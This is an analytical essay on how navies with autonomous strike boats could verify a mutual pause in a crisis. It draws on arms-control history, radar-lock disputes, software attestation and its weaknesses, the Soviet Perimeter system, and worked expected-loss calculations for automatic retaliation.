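*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the think tank CNAS, notes that a fighter pilot can tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath, but nobody can show a program that way. Horowitz and Scharre point out that an opponent can still watch how an autonomous system behaves without seeing its code. That helps less with a pause, because a boat forbidden to fire behaves just like a boat waiting for the order to fire. An article in Lawfare adds that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

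### What makes a sign informative

Suppose North's admiral thinks there is a 10 percent chance that South is cheating by pretending to pause while it prepares to attack. Out of 1,000 such crises, South would be honest in 900 and cheating in 100.

Suppose South's radio traffic goes quiet, and that this would happen with 90 percent of forces that are honestly pausing and 60 percent of those that are cheating. In 1,000 cases, 900 of them honest and 100 dishonest, North would see quiet radio traffic in 810 honest cases and 60 dishonest ones. The chance that South is cheating is then 60 in 870, or 6.9 percent, down from 10 percent, so North has learned very little.

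If South instead moves its strike boats out of range, the admiral learns much more. Suppose 80 percent of honest forces would do this during a pause, but only 10 percent of cheating ones would. Out of 900 honest cases and 100 dishonest ones, North would see the boats move away in 720 honest cases and 10 dishonest ones. The chance that South is cheating would then be 10 in 730, or about 1.4 percent.

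The second sign is better even though fewer honest pausers show it. What counts is the ratio between the two groups. If *h* is the share of honest pausers who show a sign and *c* the share of cheats, then

odds of honesty afterward = odds of honesty before × *h* / *c*

The odds start at 9 to 1. Quiet radios multiply them by 1.5 and withdrawn boats multiply them by 8.

| Sign | Honest pausers who show it | Cheats who show it | Chance of cheating if North sees it | Chance of cheating if North doesn't |
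|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet radios | 90% | 60% | 6.9% | 31% |
| Withdrawn strike boats | 80% | 10% | 1.4% | 33% |
| A light that means "paused" | 100% | 95% | 9.5% | 100% |

All these percentages are invented, and nobody has the statistics to replace them. But the table shows why a status light is nearly useless, because a cheat would switch it on too. It also shows that a missing sign can be alarming. If South leaves its boats where they are, the admiral's estimate rises from 10 percent to 33 percent.

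North could try to combine weak signs, but it would need more than five as weak as quiet radios to match the evidence from one withdrawal, even if the signs were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since one order from South's admiral to look calm could produce all of them.

### Five kinds of indicator

A sign that a force is only defending is hard to fake when giving it would put a force that is pretending to pause at a greater disadvantage than one that has really paused. The sign also has to stay reliable over time, because North learns only what South was doing when North observed it, and South may have changed its mind since.

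| Indicator | Example in the strait | Can North see it? | Cost of faking it | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Strike boats withdraw beyond missile range | Yes, by drone or satellite | High, since boats can't attack from there | About an hour |
| Logistics | Crews unload the missiles and store them ashore | Only with inspectors or close photography | High, unless South has hidden spares | Hours to days |
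| Emissions | Some radars and jammers fall silent | Yes, with a radio receiver in range | Low | Seconds |
| Activity | Scouting flights and attack drills stop | Mostly | Low for a few days | Minutes to hours |
| Software | Boats go to hold | No | Almost nothing | A second |

The reversal time for position is easy to work out. If the boats are at distance *d* from North's ships, their missiles have range *r* and they travel at speed *v*, North gets a warning of

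(*d* − *r*) / *v*

If the boats' missiles have a range of 100 kilometers and the boats withdraw to 150 kilometers, they need about 56 minutes at 15 meters a second to get back into range. North has to check on them more often than that. A satellite that passes every three hours would leave the boats enough time to return and fire unseen. North would have to continuously watch any software that South can change in a second.

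Logistics can reveal a planned attack because attackers need supplies that other forces don't. In January 2022 US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. An army on exercise has little need for them. A Ukrainian deputy defense minister denied the report at the time, so even a good indicator may be hard to confirm when it is needed.

An opponent can see a force's emissions and activity more easily, but they are harder to interpret. A silent fleet could be standing down or hiding. Japan's carriers kept radio silence as they crossed the Pacific to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked in October 1973, and Israeli analysts mistook its final preparations for another exercise.

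South could get around the software problem by making the pause physical. It could design its launchers so that they can't fire without a removable plug, then take the plugs out and show them to an inspector. The crew of a ship could put its plugs back in minutes, but sailors would have to go out to each uncrewed boat, and North might see them. Removing the plugs could therefore prevent a surprise attack without much burden on South if it intends to keep the pause.

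### How armies have shown restraint on land

The Vienna Document is the best-developed system for showing that an army isn't about to attack. European governments first adopted it in 1990 and have revised it several times. It covers the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Under the 2011 version, a government must announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and must invite observers if it involves 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Other equipment has its own thresholds. Governments also exchange data on their forces and accept a limited number of inspections.

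A state can evade the thresholds by understating the size of an exercise. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the number that requires observers, while several Western governments believed that far more were taking part. Exercises held without warning the troops beforehand don't require advance notice to other states.

The document also lets a government ask a neighbor to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation in February 2022 and got no answer. Russian troops were supposedly in Belarus for an exercise that would end on February 20, but that day Belarus announced that they would stay, and they invaded Ukraine four days later. The procedure was of some use, since a refusal to answer is evidence, but it gave Ukraine no means of stopping the attack. It would also be far too slow for the strait.

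The school of non-offensive defense, which was most active in the 1980s, wanted armies whose structure would prove their intentions. The Danish scholar Anders Boserup proposed testing whether each side's defense is stronger than the other side's attack. Both sides can pass this test at once, though they can't both be superior in total strength. In the strait, each group has ten strike missiles and stops five on average, so neither passes. If each sent six boats home, the four missiles left on each side would face defenses able to stop five on average. Chance could still let a missile through, but North could check the balance by counting boats, without knowing anything about the software.

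Another Danish scholar, Bjørn Møller, developed the idea through the 1980s and 1990s. Some of its designs used logistics to limit where a force could fight well. In the "spider and web" model of the German analyst Lutz Unterseher, mobile units would draw their fuel, ammunition and information from a fixed network on home soil, so they could fight well inside the web but poorly outside it. A navy could similarly limit its uncrewed boats by giving them too little fuel to reach the other shore or by making them depend on a coastal data link.

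Critics replied that an army that can't advance can't retake lost ground. But the Soviet Union adopted part of the idea in December 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced that it would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The withdrawal included units trained for assault river crossings, which defenders rarely need to make.

The Minsk agreement of February 2015 required the two sides in the war in eastern Ukraine to pull their heavy artillery at least 50 kilometers apart, and some long-range rockets up to 140 kilometers apart. Unarmed OSCE monitors checked storage sites, patrolled the front and flew drones.

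Heavy guns were a good choice of indicator because they are large, easy to recognize and useless beyond their range. But the monitors had trouble getting full inventories, so they couldn't tell whether a side had withdrawn everything. Guards turned them away from some sites, and their drones were jammed or shot at. They also patrolled mainly by day, and a howitzer 25 kilometers behind the line, moving at 40 kilometers an hour, can return in about 40 minutes, fire at night and leave before morning. The mission recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone. It could often show that a gun was missing or in the wrong place, but no one had agreed to take much action in response.

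Ships and boats are easier to move than howitzers, and watching them is more dangerous. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) points out that monitoring a rival's naval exercise leads to close encounters, particularly when the monitors are inside the exercise area. In the strait, North would probably check on South's boats with scout drones, and the crisis began when South shot down a scout drone. The two navies would need to agree on corridors for such drones, and South's software would have to recognize them.

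### When a defensive radar looks like an attack

Point defense needs radar, and some of that radar looks hostile to whoever detects it. A ship's search radar rotates, so its beam sweeps past each object briefly and returns a few seconds later. A fire-control radar stays pointed at one object to measure its position and speed precisely. Reference material for *MOD's final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2019) shows that a receiver picks up regular pulses from a search radar and a strong continuous signal from a fire-control radar.

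A slow search radar can't aim a gun at a missile. If the radar turns once every four seconds, a missile flying at 300 meters a second covers 1,200 meters between sweeps, which is more than half of the gun's two-kilometer range. South's guns therefore need a radar that can track the missile continuously.

Navies in the western Pacific have a code of conduct that discourages pointing fire-control radars at each other. They endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) by an overwhelming majority in April 2014, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet. The English text, which a blogger reproduced in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), lists actions that "the prudent commander might generally avoid," including simulating an attack by aiming guns, missiles, fire-control radars, torpedo tubes or other weapons at a ship or aircraft. The code isn't legally binding. It counts uncrewed aircraft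 as naval aircraft, but its definition of a naval ship doesn't mention uncrewed boats.

CUES doesn't stop South from tracking a missile, since its advice concerns ships and aircraft that a navy encounters. An unidentified drone is harder, because South may need a precise radar track to identify it, and North may detect the tracking and interpret it as preparation to fire.

Japan and South Korea argued about such a signal in December 2018, when Japan said that a South Korean destroyer had directed its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft off the Noto Peninsula. Ships point such radars at a target immediately before firing, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel directing its fire-control radar* (2019). South Korea denied directing the radar at the aircraft and demanded an apology for what it said was a dangerously low flight.

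Japan published the signal converted into sound, but a recording proves little to someone who doesn't know what the radar normally sounds like. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Releases Audio of Naval Incident with South Korea* reports that Japan asked for data on the destroyer's radar so that experts could assess the incident fully. South Korea rejected the request, and by Japan's account a spokesperson called it "extremely rude." Both countries are American allies and neither was preparing to attack the other, yet in June 2024 they agreed on steps to prevent a repeat without settling what had happened.

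Japan's Ministry of Defense reported in *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) that on December 6, 2025, J-15 fighters from the Chinese carrier Liaoning intermittently illuminated Japanese F-15s southeast of Okinawa, first for about three minutes and then, two hours later, for about half an hour. Neither government disputes that the Chinese radars were on, but they disagree about the purpose. A Chinese spokesman said that carrier aircraft of all countries use search radar in flight training, partly for safety, according to Jiji Press' *China Claims Radar Lock-On Conducted for Search Purposes*. The Japanese government replied that pilots don't switch a safety radar on and off, because doing so risks an incident (Jiji Press' *Japan Rejects China's Claim on Radar Use*).

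A later statement from Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) explains why the argument is hard to settle. A fighter's radar is used for both searching and fire control, so a pilot who detects the beam can't clearly tell which purpose it is serving. Japan treated a continuous signal as the mark of a fire-control radar in the 2018 case, but its evidence in 2025 was an intermittent signal. The two positions are consistent because the radars were of different types, but software that used one simple rule to recognize a threat would get one of the cases wrong.

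The two governments also disagreed about notification. China's navy said it had announced the exercise beforehand, according to Newsday (2025). The *Japan Ministry of Defense Statement on the Radar Incident* (2025) confirms that a Chinese ship radioed that flight training was about to begin, but says the message did not give the scale or airspace and that China had issued no formal notices to pilots or ships. The ministry also said the Japanese fighters did not use their radars on the Chinese jets. If a pause announcement were as vague as that radio message, the two sides could later disagree about what it had covered.

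South can reduce the problem by leaving its search radars on and its fire-control radars silent until an object meets the definition of an incoming weapon. A low-flying missile appears on the search radar about 86 seconds before it comes within range of the gun. That is usually enough time to start the fire-control radar, but not if the missile first appears from behind a headland five kilometers away.

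This would prevent many false alarms, but it wouldn't show that South was honest. A cheating force doesn't need the gun's fire-control radar to launch a strike, so it could also keep that radar silent until it attacked. Newer warships also have radars that search and track at the same time, so a receiver may not be able to tell searching from tracking.

### Rules for how autonomous systems behave

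Since an opponent can see behavior but not code, Horowitz and Scharre suggest building agreements around behavior. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules against dangerous maneuvers and harassment between their ships and agreed to consult regularly. An equivalent for autonomous systems could include notice of deployments, a hotline and areas where no autonomous weapon may go.

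An off-limits area works well as an indicator of a pause because both navies can see whether a strike boat is inside it. CNAS warns that such areas are hardest to agree on where governments dispute who owns the water, because keeping forces out might look like giving up a claim.

The two authors also discuss marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. They accept that governments would need strong reasons to use the markings truthfully, and warn that a signal opponents trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal. If South marked a boat "defensive mode", for example, North might feel reassured without knowing that South counted shooting down a helicopter as defense.

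Another proposal is a "shoot-second posture", under which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires at them first. If every navy adopted it, no machine would start the shooting. But North can't check in advance whether South's boats follow it, because the only real test is to fire at one and see how it responds.

Agreements of this kind have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. China and India had agreed not to use firearms near their disputed border, and their troops mostly kept to this when they fought there in 2020, which probably saved lives. That rule is simple, and a soldier who hears a shot knows at once that someone has broken it.

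### Showing what the software is set to

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wanted a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing their own targets but allow remotely controlled ones. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, they noted that a software switch might be enough to convert one kind into the other, and that inspectors could almost never prove that a program had no hidden autonomous option. They proposed checking after each attack whether a person had ordered it.

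Their method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. For a remotely controlled strike boat, it would work like this:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the boat to fire. The console saves the video, the data on the screen and the command.
2. A sealed "glass box" on the console, with hardware and software that everyone can inspect, calculates a hash of that record and adds the time.
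3. The box sends the hash to a second box on the boat, which also detects the launch and notes when it happened.
4. The navy keeps the full record. International inspectors periodically collect only the hashes.
5. If someone suspects that the boat fired by itself, the navy hands over its record, and the inspectors check it against the hash.

If the operator's command came at 14:02:10, a person could have ordered a launch at 14:02:12, but no command from that console caused a launch at 14:02:08. Anyone who steals the hashes learns nothing about tactics from them.

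The records could help after the first exchange in the strait, when South wants to know whether North's admiral or North's software fired the two missiles. They wouldn't help while the missiles were in the air. They also show only what a weapon did, not what it is allowed to do next. A hash proves that nobody altered a record later, but it doesn't prove that the record was true when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann call their proposal a conceptual sketch, and it would exempt some supervised defenses against incoming weapons, so South's point defense could stay automatic.

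Remote attestation comes closer to showing a weapon's present state. A security chip calculates a hash of the software a computer has loaded and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved program. Companies already use this to check servers they rent. In principle, a chip in each strike boat could sign a report every few seconds that the approved program is running and set to hold.

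North would still have to take several things on trust. South could install a second computer that fires the missiles without going through the first. The message doesn't cover boats that South never declared. South's engineers can also take the chip apart, since South owns the boat. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from current server processors. Anyone who has such a key can sign false messages. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which South would have.

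Most recent work on verification concerns data centers. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways governments could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers. They note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Unlike a strike boat at sea, a data center stays in one place, uses a great deal of power and can admit inspectors.

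Hashing and attestation work in ordinary computing, though researchers have demonstrated attacks on attestation. No navy is publicly known to have proved to a rival what a weapon is permitted to do. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by Gubrud and Altmann, proposes combining records with on-site inspections and ordinary intelligence. For a pause, it would probably be more useful to combine a software setting with something North can see, such as a missing firing plug or 50 kilometers of extra distance at sea.

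### What transparency gives away

If South proves that its strike boats can't fire, it also shows North that it can't hit back quickly. This would reassure North if it had no plan to attack, but would show it the best time to attack if it did. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in 2020. Monitoring good enough to show that a rival is complying may also reveal enough to make the rival easier to attack, and they argue that this is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

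The indicators that best show a force is only defending also tend to give away the most useful military information. If South gathers its strike boats in a harbor where North can count them, North can also destroy them there with a few missiles. If North inspects the permission software, it might learn that a gun ignores anything slower than 200 meters a second, and could then attack with slow drones. South Korea faced a milder version of this problem in 2019, when Japan asked for a destroyer's radar data. Handing over the data might have cleared the crew, but it would have shown Japan's forces what the radar could do.

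Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem, because they want to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how to build one. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested a method for this using neutron beams and metal cubes. Their detectors could show whether two hidden arrangements of cubes matched without recording what either looked like. The method compares physical objects, and nobody has adapted it to a weapon's permissions, which can change after the inspectors leave.

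South can also limit what it reveals. North needs to know that the boats are out of range or can't fire, but not how many interceptors South has left or what its guns are set not to fire at. South could divide the boats among several harbors so that one salvo can't destroy them all, and the two navies could withdraw in stages so that neither is exposed alone. Each extra harbor is another place for North's inspectors to check and where a cheat could hide a boat.

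## Fail-deadly defaults and automatic retaliation

South could try to deter an attack on its paused force by announcing that its strike boats will regain permission to fire as soon as a missile hits one of its ships, without waiting for an order. That would be a fail-deadly default, which answers a failure or an attack with force. The idea comes from nuclear planning, although the US Air Force chose the opposite default for its bombers in the 1950s.

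### Bombers that turned back

The U.S. Air Force feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. It could save them by launching at the first warning, but the warning might be false. The Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes a procedure called "Fail Safe" that was meant to solve this problem. Crews would take off toward their targets but turn for home at a set point on the route unless they had received a "go" word.

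Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reports that the turning point varied from mission to mission, and that a crew ordered to continue still had to check the order with their base. Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, called its system Positive Control. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the command kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock for three months in late 1958, on a route over Canada and Greenland.

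In the Air Force's tests, 95 percent of the aircraft received the "go" word. Out of 100 bombers sent to a real war, about five would have gone home by mistake, and an enemy who silenced the transmitters could have turned back all of them. Those risks were acceptable if a bomber that wrongly turns back does far less harm than one that wrongly attacks. The same reasoning would apply to North's missiles if they aborted whenever they lost a signal to continue.

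The chief of staff was too optimistic when he wrote that the procedure would get the bombers airborne "without the slightest risk" if the alert was false. B-52s on later airborne patrols crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material. The safe default also made the Air Force readier to launch the bombers. Because they would turn back by themselves, the chief of staff had instructed Strategic Air Command to launch them automatically in a defense emergency.

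### Perimeter

Soviet planners worried that an order to retaliate might never arrive. Viktor Surikov, who spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles and related systems, said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders didn't believe their forces could absorb an American first strike and respond effectively. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes his 1993 interview.

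The Soviet answer was Perimeter, informally called the Dead Hand. It went on combat duty in 1985, as the journalist David Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012). One of Hoffman's sources was Valery Yarynich, a colonel whose job had been to get the troubled system working. In the early 1990s Yarynich had also shared details with Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert, who then made the system public. Their accounts and later ones give roughly this sequence:

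1. In a crisis, the General Staff switches the system on by sending a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground shock.
3. If the sensors detect them, the system checks its link to the General Staff. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that if the link works and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
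4. Three or four officers in the bunker go through a checklist, which Hoffman described in an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009). They confirm that the system is on, that they have lost all contact with their leaders and that nuclear weapons have struck. If so, they may launch.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders as they fly over the missile fields. The missiles can then fire without any action by their own crews.

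The Soviets tested the last step on November 13, 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a missile there, which took off for a target area in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

The witnesses disagree about whether people make the final decision to launch. In December 1992, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that the system would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone having to push a button (Hines and Mishulovich, *Interview with Colonel General*). Nine months later, Surikov said that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger, but that it "was never realized" because Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's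 advice.

Both records are summaries based on notes, not transcripts. Surikov's version seems more likely, because it fits what Yarynich described and Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Blair's article could support either man, since it describes a small team who carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else is automatic.

The witnesses do agree that the system stays off until a crisis. When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that it wasn't on. Their accounts don't support the popular image of a machine that constantly watches for an attack and could end the world unaided at any moment.

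Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. Korobushin said that Soviet satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but that officers considered an attack confirmed only when radar picked it up, about 14 minutes before impact. A leader then had about ten minutes to decide, and the warning could be mistaken. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait and leave the decision to the officers in the bunker. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which a Russian source named Zheleznyakov says the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

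### The letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and a chosen deputy.

The options in Britain's letters of last resort reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander and putting the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so nobody else learns which option was chosen. Losing contact leads to a human decision, made partly in advance. That decision may be not to fire, but an attacker can't count on it.

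According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### Why a certain reply might deter

The argument for a fail-deadly system has three premises:

1. An enemy will attack only if it expects to disable the other side's command, so that no reply comes.
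2. A reply that doesn't depend on the survival of that command removes this hope.
3. The device won't trigger unless there has been an attack.

If all three premises hold, the device prevents the attack and never has to fire. The theory behind the second premise comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat fails if the enemy expects you to back down. Retaliating after a nuclear attack can't bring anyone back, so a surviving leader might well refuse to order it. The threat becomes believable if you have arranged things so that you no longer have a choice, which Schelling called commitment.

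A commitment works only if the other side knows about it, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich told Hoffman that this was utter stupidity. The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, who knew about the system.

Schelling also argued that a threat doesn't have to be certain. He described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which both sides know that events could slip out of control even if neither would deliberately choose war. In a later book he compared it to two climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Neither would jump, but if one steps closer to the edge, both become more likely to fall.

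Let *r* be the chance of a reply, *L* the attacker's loss if it comes and *G* the gain from attacking. The attack doesn't pay when

*r* × *L* > *G*

If an attacker would lose 20 times what it stood to gain, any chance of retaliation above 5 percent is enough to deter it. An enemy who can't find a British submarine and doesn't know what its letter of last resort says may therefore hold back, even though no automatic system guarantees retaliation. This weakens the case for automation, at least against an enemy who weighs the likely gains and losses.

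The first premise assumes an enemy who weighs the retaliation before attacking, but some attacks are accidents, as when a pilot fires at the wrong ship. The third premise is the hardest to check. Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter, but that it clearly increased in a crisis. As a safeguard, the Soviets left the system off until a crisis, so it would have been on when a false sign of attack was most believable.

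### A proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might need an automatic system too. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive in the 1950s, but land-based missiles cut the warning time to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones to about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles might cut it to six minutes, which Lowther and McGiffin thought could be too little time for a president to decide and send an order.

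They considered four responses. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, or adopt a policy of attacking first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent. It could also station missiles close to its adversaries, so that those adversaries had equally little time to react and more reason to negotiate. The fourth option was to have a president approve responses in advance and let artificial intelligence detect an attack, choose a fitting response and direct it.

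The American system would go further than Perimeter, which waits until nuclear weapons have exploded and contact has been lost. It would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, so a false warning alone could start a war. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI's failures are "numerous." They also note that a game-playing program learns from many games, but nobody can practice a nuclear war that way. They write that the shrinking time to decide concerns them more than which solution the country chooses.

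Critics responded within weeks. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the United States should not revive the idea of an American dead hand.

The proposal also seems to solve a problem the United States doesn't have. American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack that left the president no time to respond, and they could retaliate hours later. Other countries may be more vulnerable to such an attack. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. Russia apparently still has one, called Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the Russian missile forces, said it was working and had been improved.

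### What governments have promised

Governments have since made several nonbinding pledges to leave nuclear decisions to people. At a September 2024 summit in Seoul, 60 of about 100 countries promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in any use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China didn't sign, but two months later it agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this agreement a valuable first step.

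President Trump and President Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This is one official's account, and the declaration that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin the day before promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control soon afterward, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted (WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

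None of these pledges clearly rules out a fail-deadly system. In Hoffman's account of Perimeter, people in a bunker make the decision. Even a fully automatic trigger would need someone to switch it on, and a government could call that human involvement. An admiral who set a fleet to retaliate automatically could use the same excuse, and could also argue that missile fire from a few boats is not a major military operation.

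### A paused force that re-arms when hit

On a crewed ship, regaining permission to strike only means that an officer may order a strike. An autonomous strike boat can choose and attack targets as soon as its permission returns, so restoring that permission automatically amounts to automatic retaliation. Doing so also breaks the rule proposed earlier that a boat ordered to hold should wait for a new order it can verify.

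South's engineers would have to decide what counts as a hit. Suppose the strike boats switch from hold to free when shock sensors on any ship report an explosion. A mine, a fire in an ammunition store, or a missile fired by mistake from another South ship could trigger the switch. A third party that wanted a war between North and South could also trigger it by hitting a South ship with a single missile.

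Automatic retaliation can be wrong even when sensors correctly detect an attack. After Iraq attacked the USS Stark, apparently by mistake, it apologized and the United States did not retaliate. An automatic response would have led to a battle.

South could borrow Perimeter's checklist and require a lost link as well as a hit. If the shock sensors give a false alarm in 3 percent of pauses and the link is down 10 percent of the time, requiring both cuts the rate of false triggers to 0.3 percent, provided the two are independent. They may not be, since a fire on the flagship could set off the sensors and destroy the radio. If North jams the link throughout the pause, the second condition is always met and the rate goes back to 3 percent.

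The first premise of the nuclear argument is also weaker at sea. To prevent a reply, North would have to silence ten captains, and even the most damaging first strike in the earlier salvo example disabled only half the ships. The country of South would also survive and could respond the next day from somewhere else. Automatic re-arming mostly gives South speed, since its boats could fire before a second salvo destroyed them.

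### What false triggers cost

Some invented numbers show what South would be trading. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that North attacks during a pause, and count South's loss from an attack as 1. If South announces that its boats will re-arm automatically, the chance of attack falls to 1 percent. But any exchange the boats start escalates into general retaliation and costs South 2 in total, whether or not North really attacked. Suppose also that a false trigger occurs in 3 percent of pauses. South's expected loss is then:

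- without automatic re-arming, 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- with automatic re-arming, (0.01 + 0.03) × 2 = 0.08

Over 100 such pauses, re-arming prevents four attacks but starts three wars by mistake, and the one attack that still happens does twice as much damage. If false triggers occurred in 1.5 percent of pauses, South would be equally well off with or without re-arming.

More generally, let *a* be the chance of attack without re-arming, *b* the chance with it and *k* the cost of general retaliation as a multiple of the cost of an attack. Re-arming is worthwhile only if the false-trigger rate *f* satisfies

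*f* < *a* / *k* − *b*

The table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Loss without re-arming | Loss with re-arming and 3% false triggers | Break-even false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.5% |
| Re-arming deters every attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.5% |
| Re-arming cuts the chance of attack only to 2% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| General retaliation costs 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0% |
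| A tenser crisis, where the chance falls from 10% to 2% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3% |
| A calmer one, where it falls from 1% to 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.3% |

With a 3 percent false-trigger rate, even a perfect deterrent makes South worse off. Re-arming works best in the tensest crises, but false triggers are probably more common then too.

The case for re-arming is stronger if South's officers would order general retaliation after half of all attacks even without it. The average loss from an attack without re-arming is then 1.5, and the break-even rate rises to 2.75 percent.

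The risk of a false trigger also grows with the length of the pause. If the 3 percent applies to each week, the chance of at least one false trigger in four weeks is about 11 percent, whereas the danger of attack may be greatest in the first few hours. If North adopts the same default with the same error rate, the chance that one side's boats start a war by mistake is about 6 percent, and South's expected loss rises to about 0.14. North's sensors would register a mistaken salvo from South as a real attack, so North's boats would re-arm as well.

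Nobody has real values for these numbers, and they would be hard to get. South's testers would need to run about 200 realistic trial pauses without a false trigger to be 95 percent confident that false triggers occur in fewer than 1.5 percent of pauses. No test could measure how much the default deters North.

### Alerting a person instead

South could instead arrange for a hit to alert an officer but release nothing. The boats could update their target tracks but would stay on hold until the officer ordered a strike.

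North would be less sure of a reply, so suppose the chance of attack falls to 2 percent instead of 1. Suppose also that the officer orders general retaliation after half of real attacks, which makes the average attack cost 1.5, and mistakes one false alert in ten for an attack. The expected loss is

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.03 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.036

That is better than either doing nothing or re-arming automatically. The advantage over doing nothing depends on how far the alert deters North. If the alert cuts the chance of attack only to 3 percent, South's expected loss is 0.051, about the same as with no alert. The advantage over automatic re-arming is more robust. With the other numbers unchanged, automatic re-arming does better only if false triggers occur in fewer than about 0.6 percent of pauses.

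The officer may also have more time than a commander warned of incoming missiles, and a call to the ship may establish whether it was hit. If the ships' point defense is still running, the officer doesn't have to launch anything to protect the ships from the next missile.

North might try to jam the link to this officer, or kill the officer in the first salvo. South could therefore send the alert to every captain and to a headquarters on shore, with an agreed order of succession so that only one of them can release the boats. South's admiral could leave each captain sealed instructions, as a prime minister does for a submarine commander, including an instruction not to fire.

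## Whether a partial pause still calms a crisis

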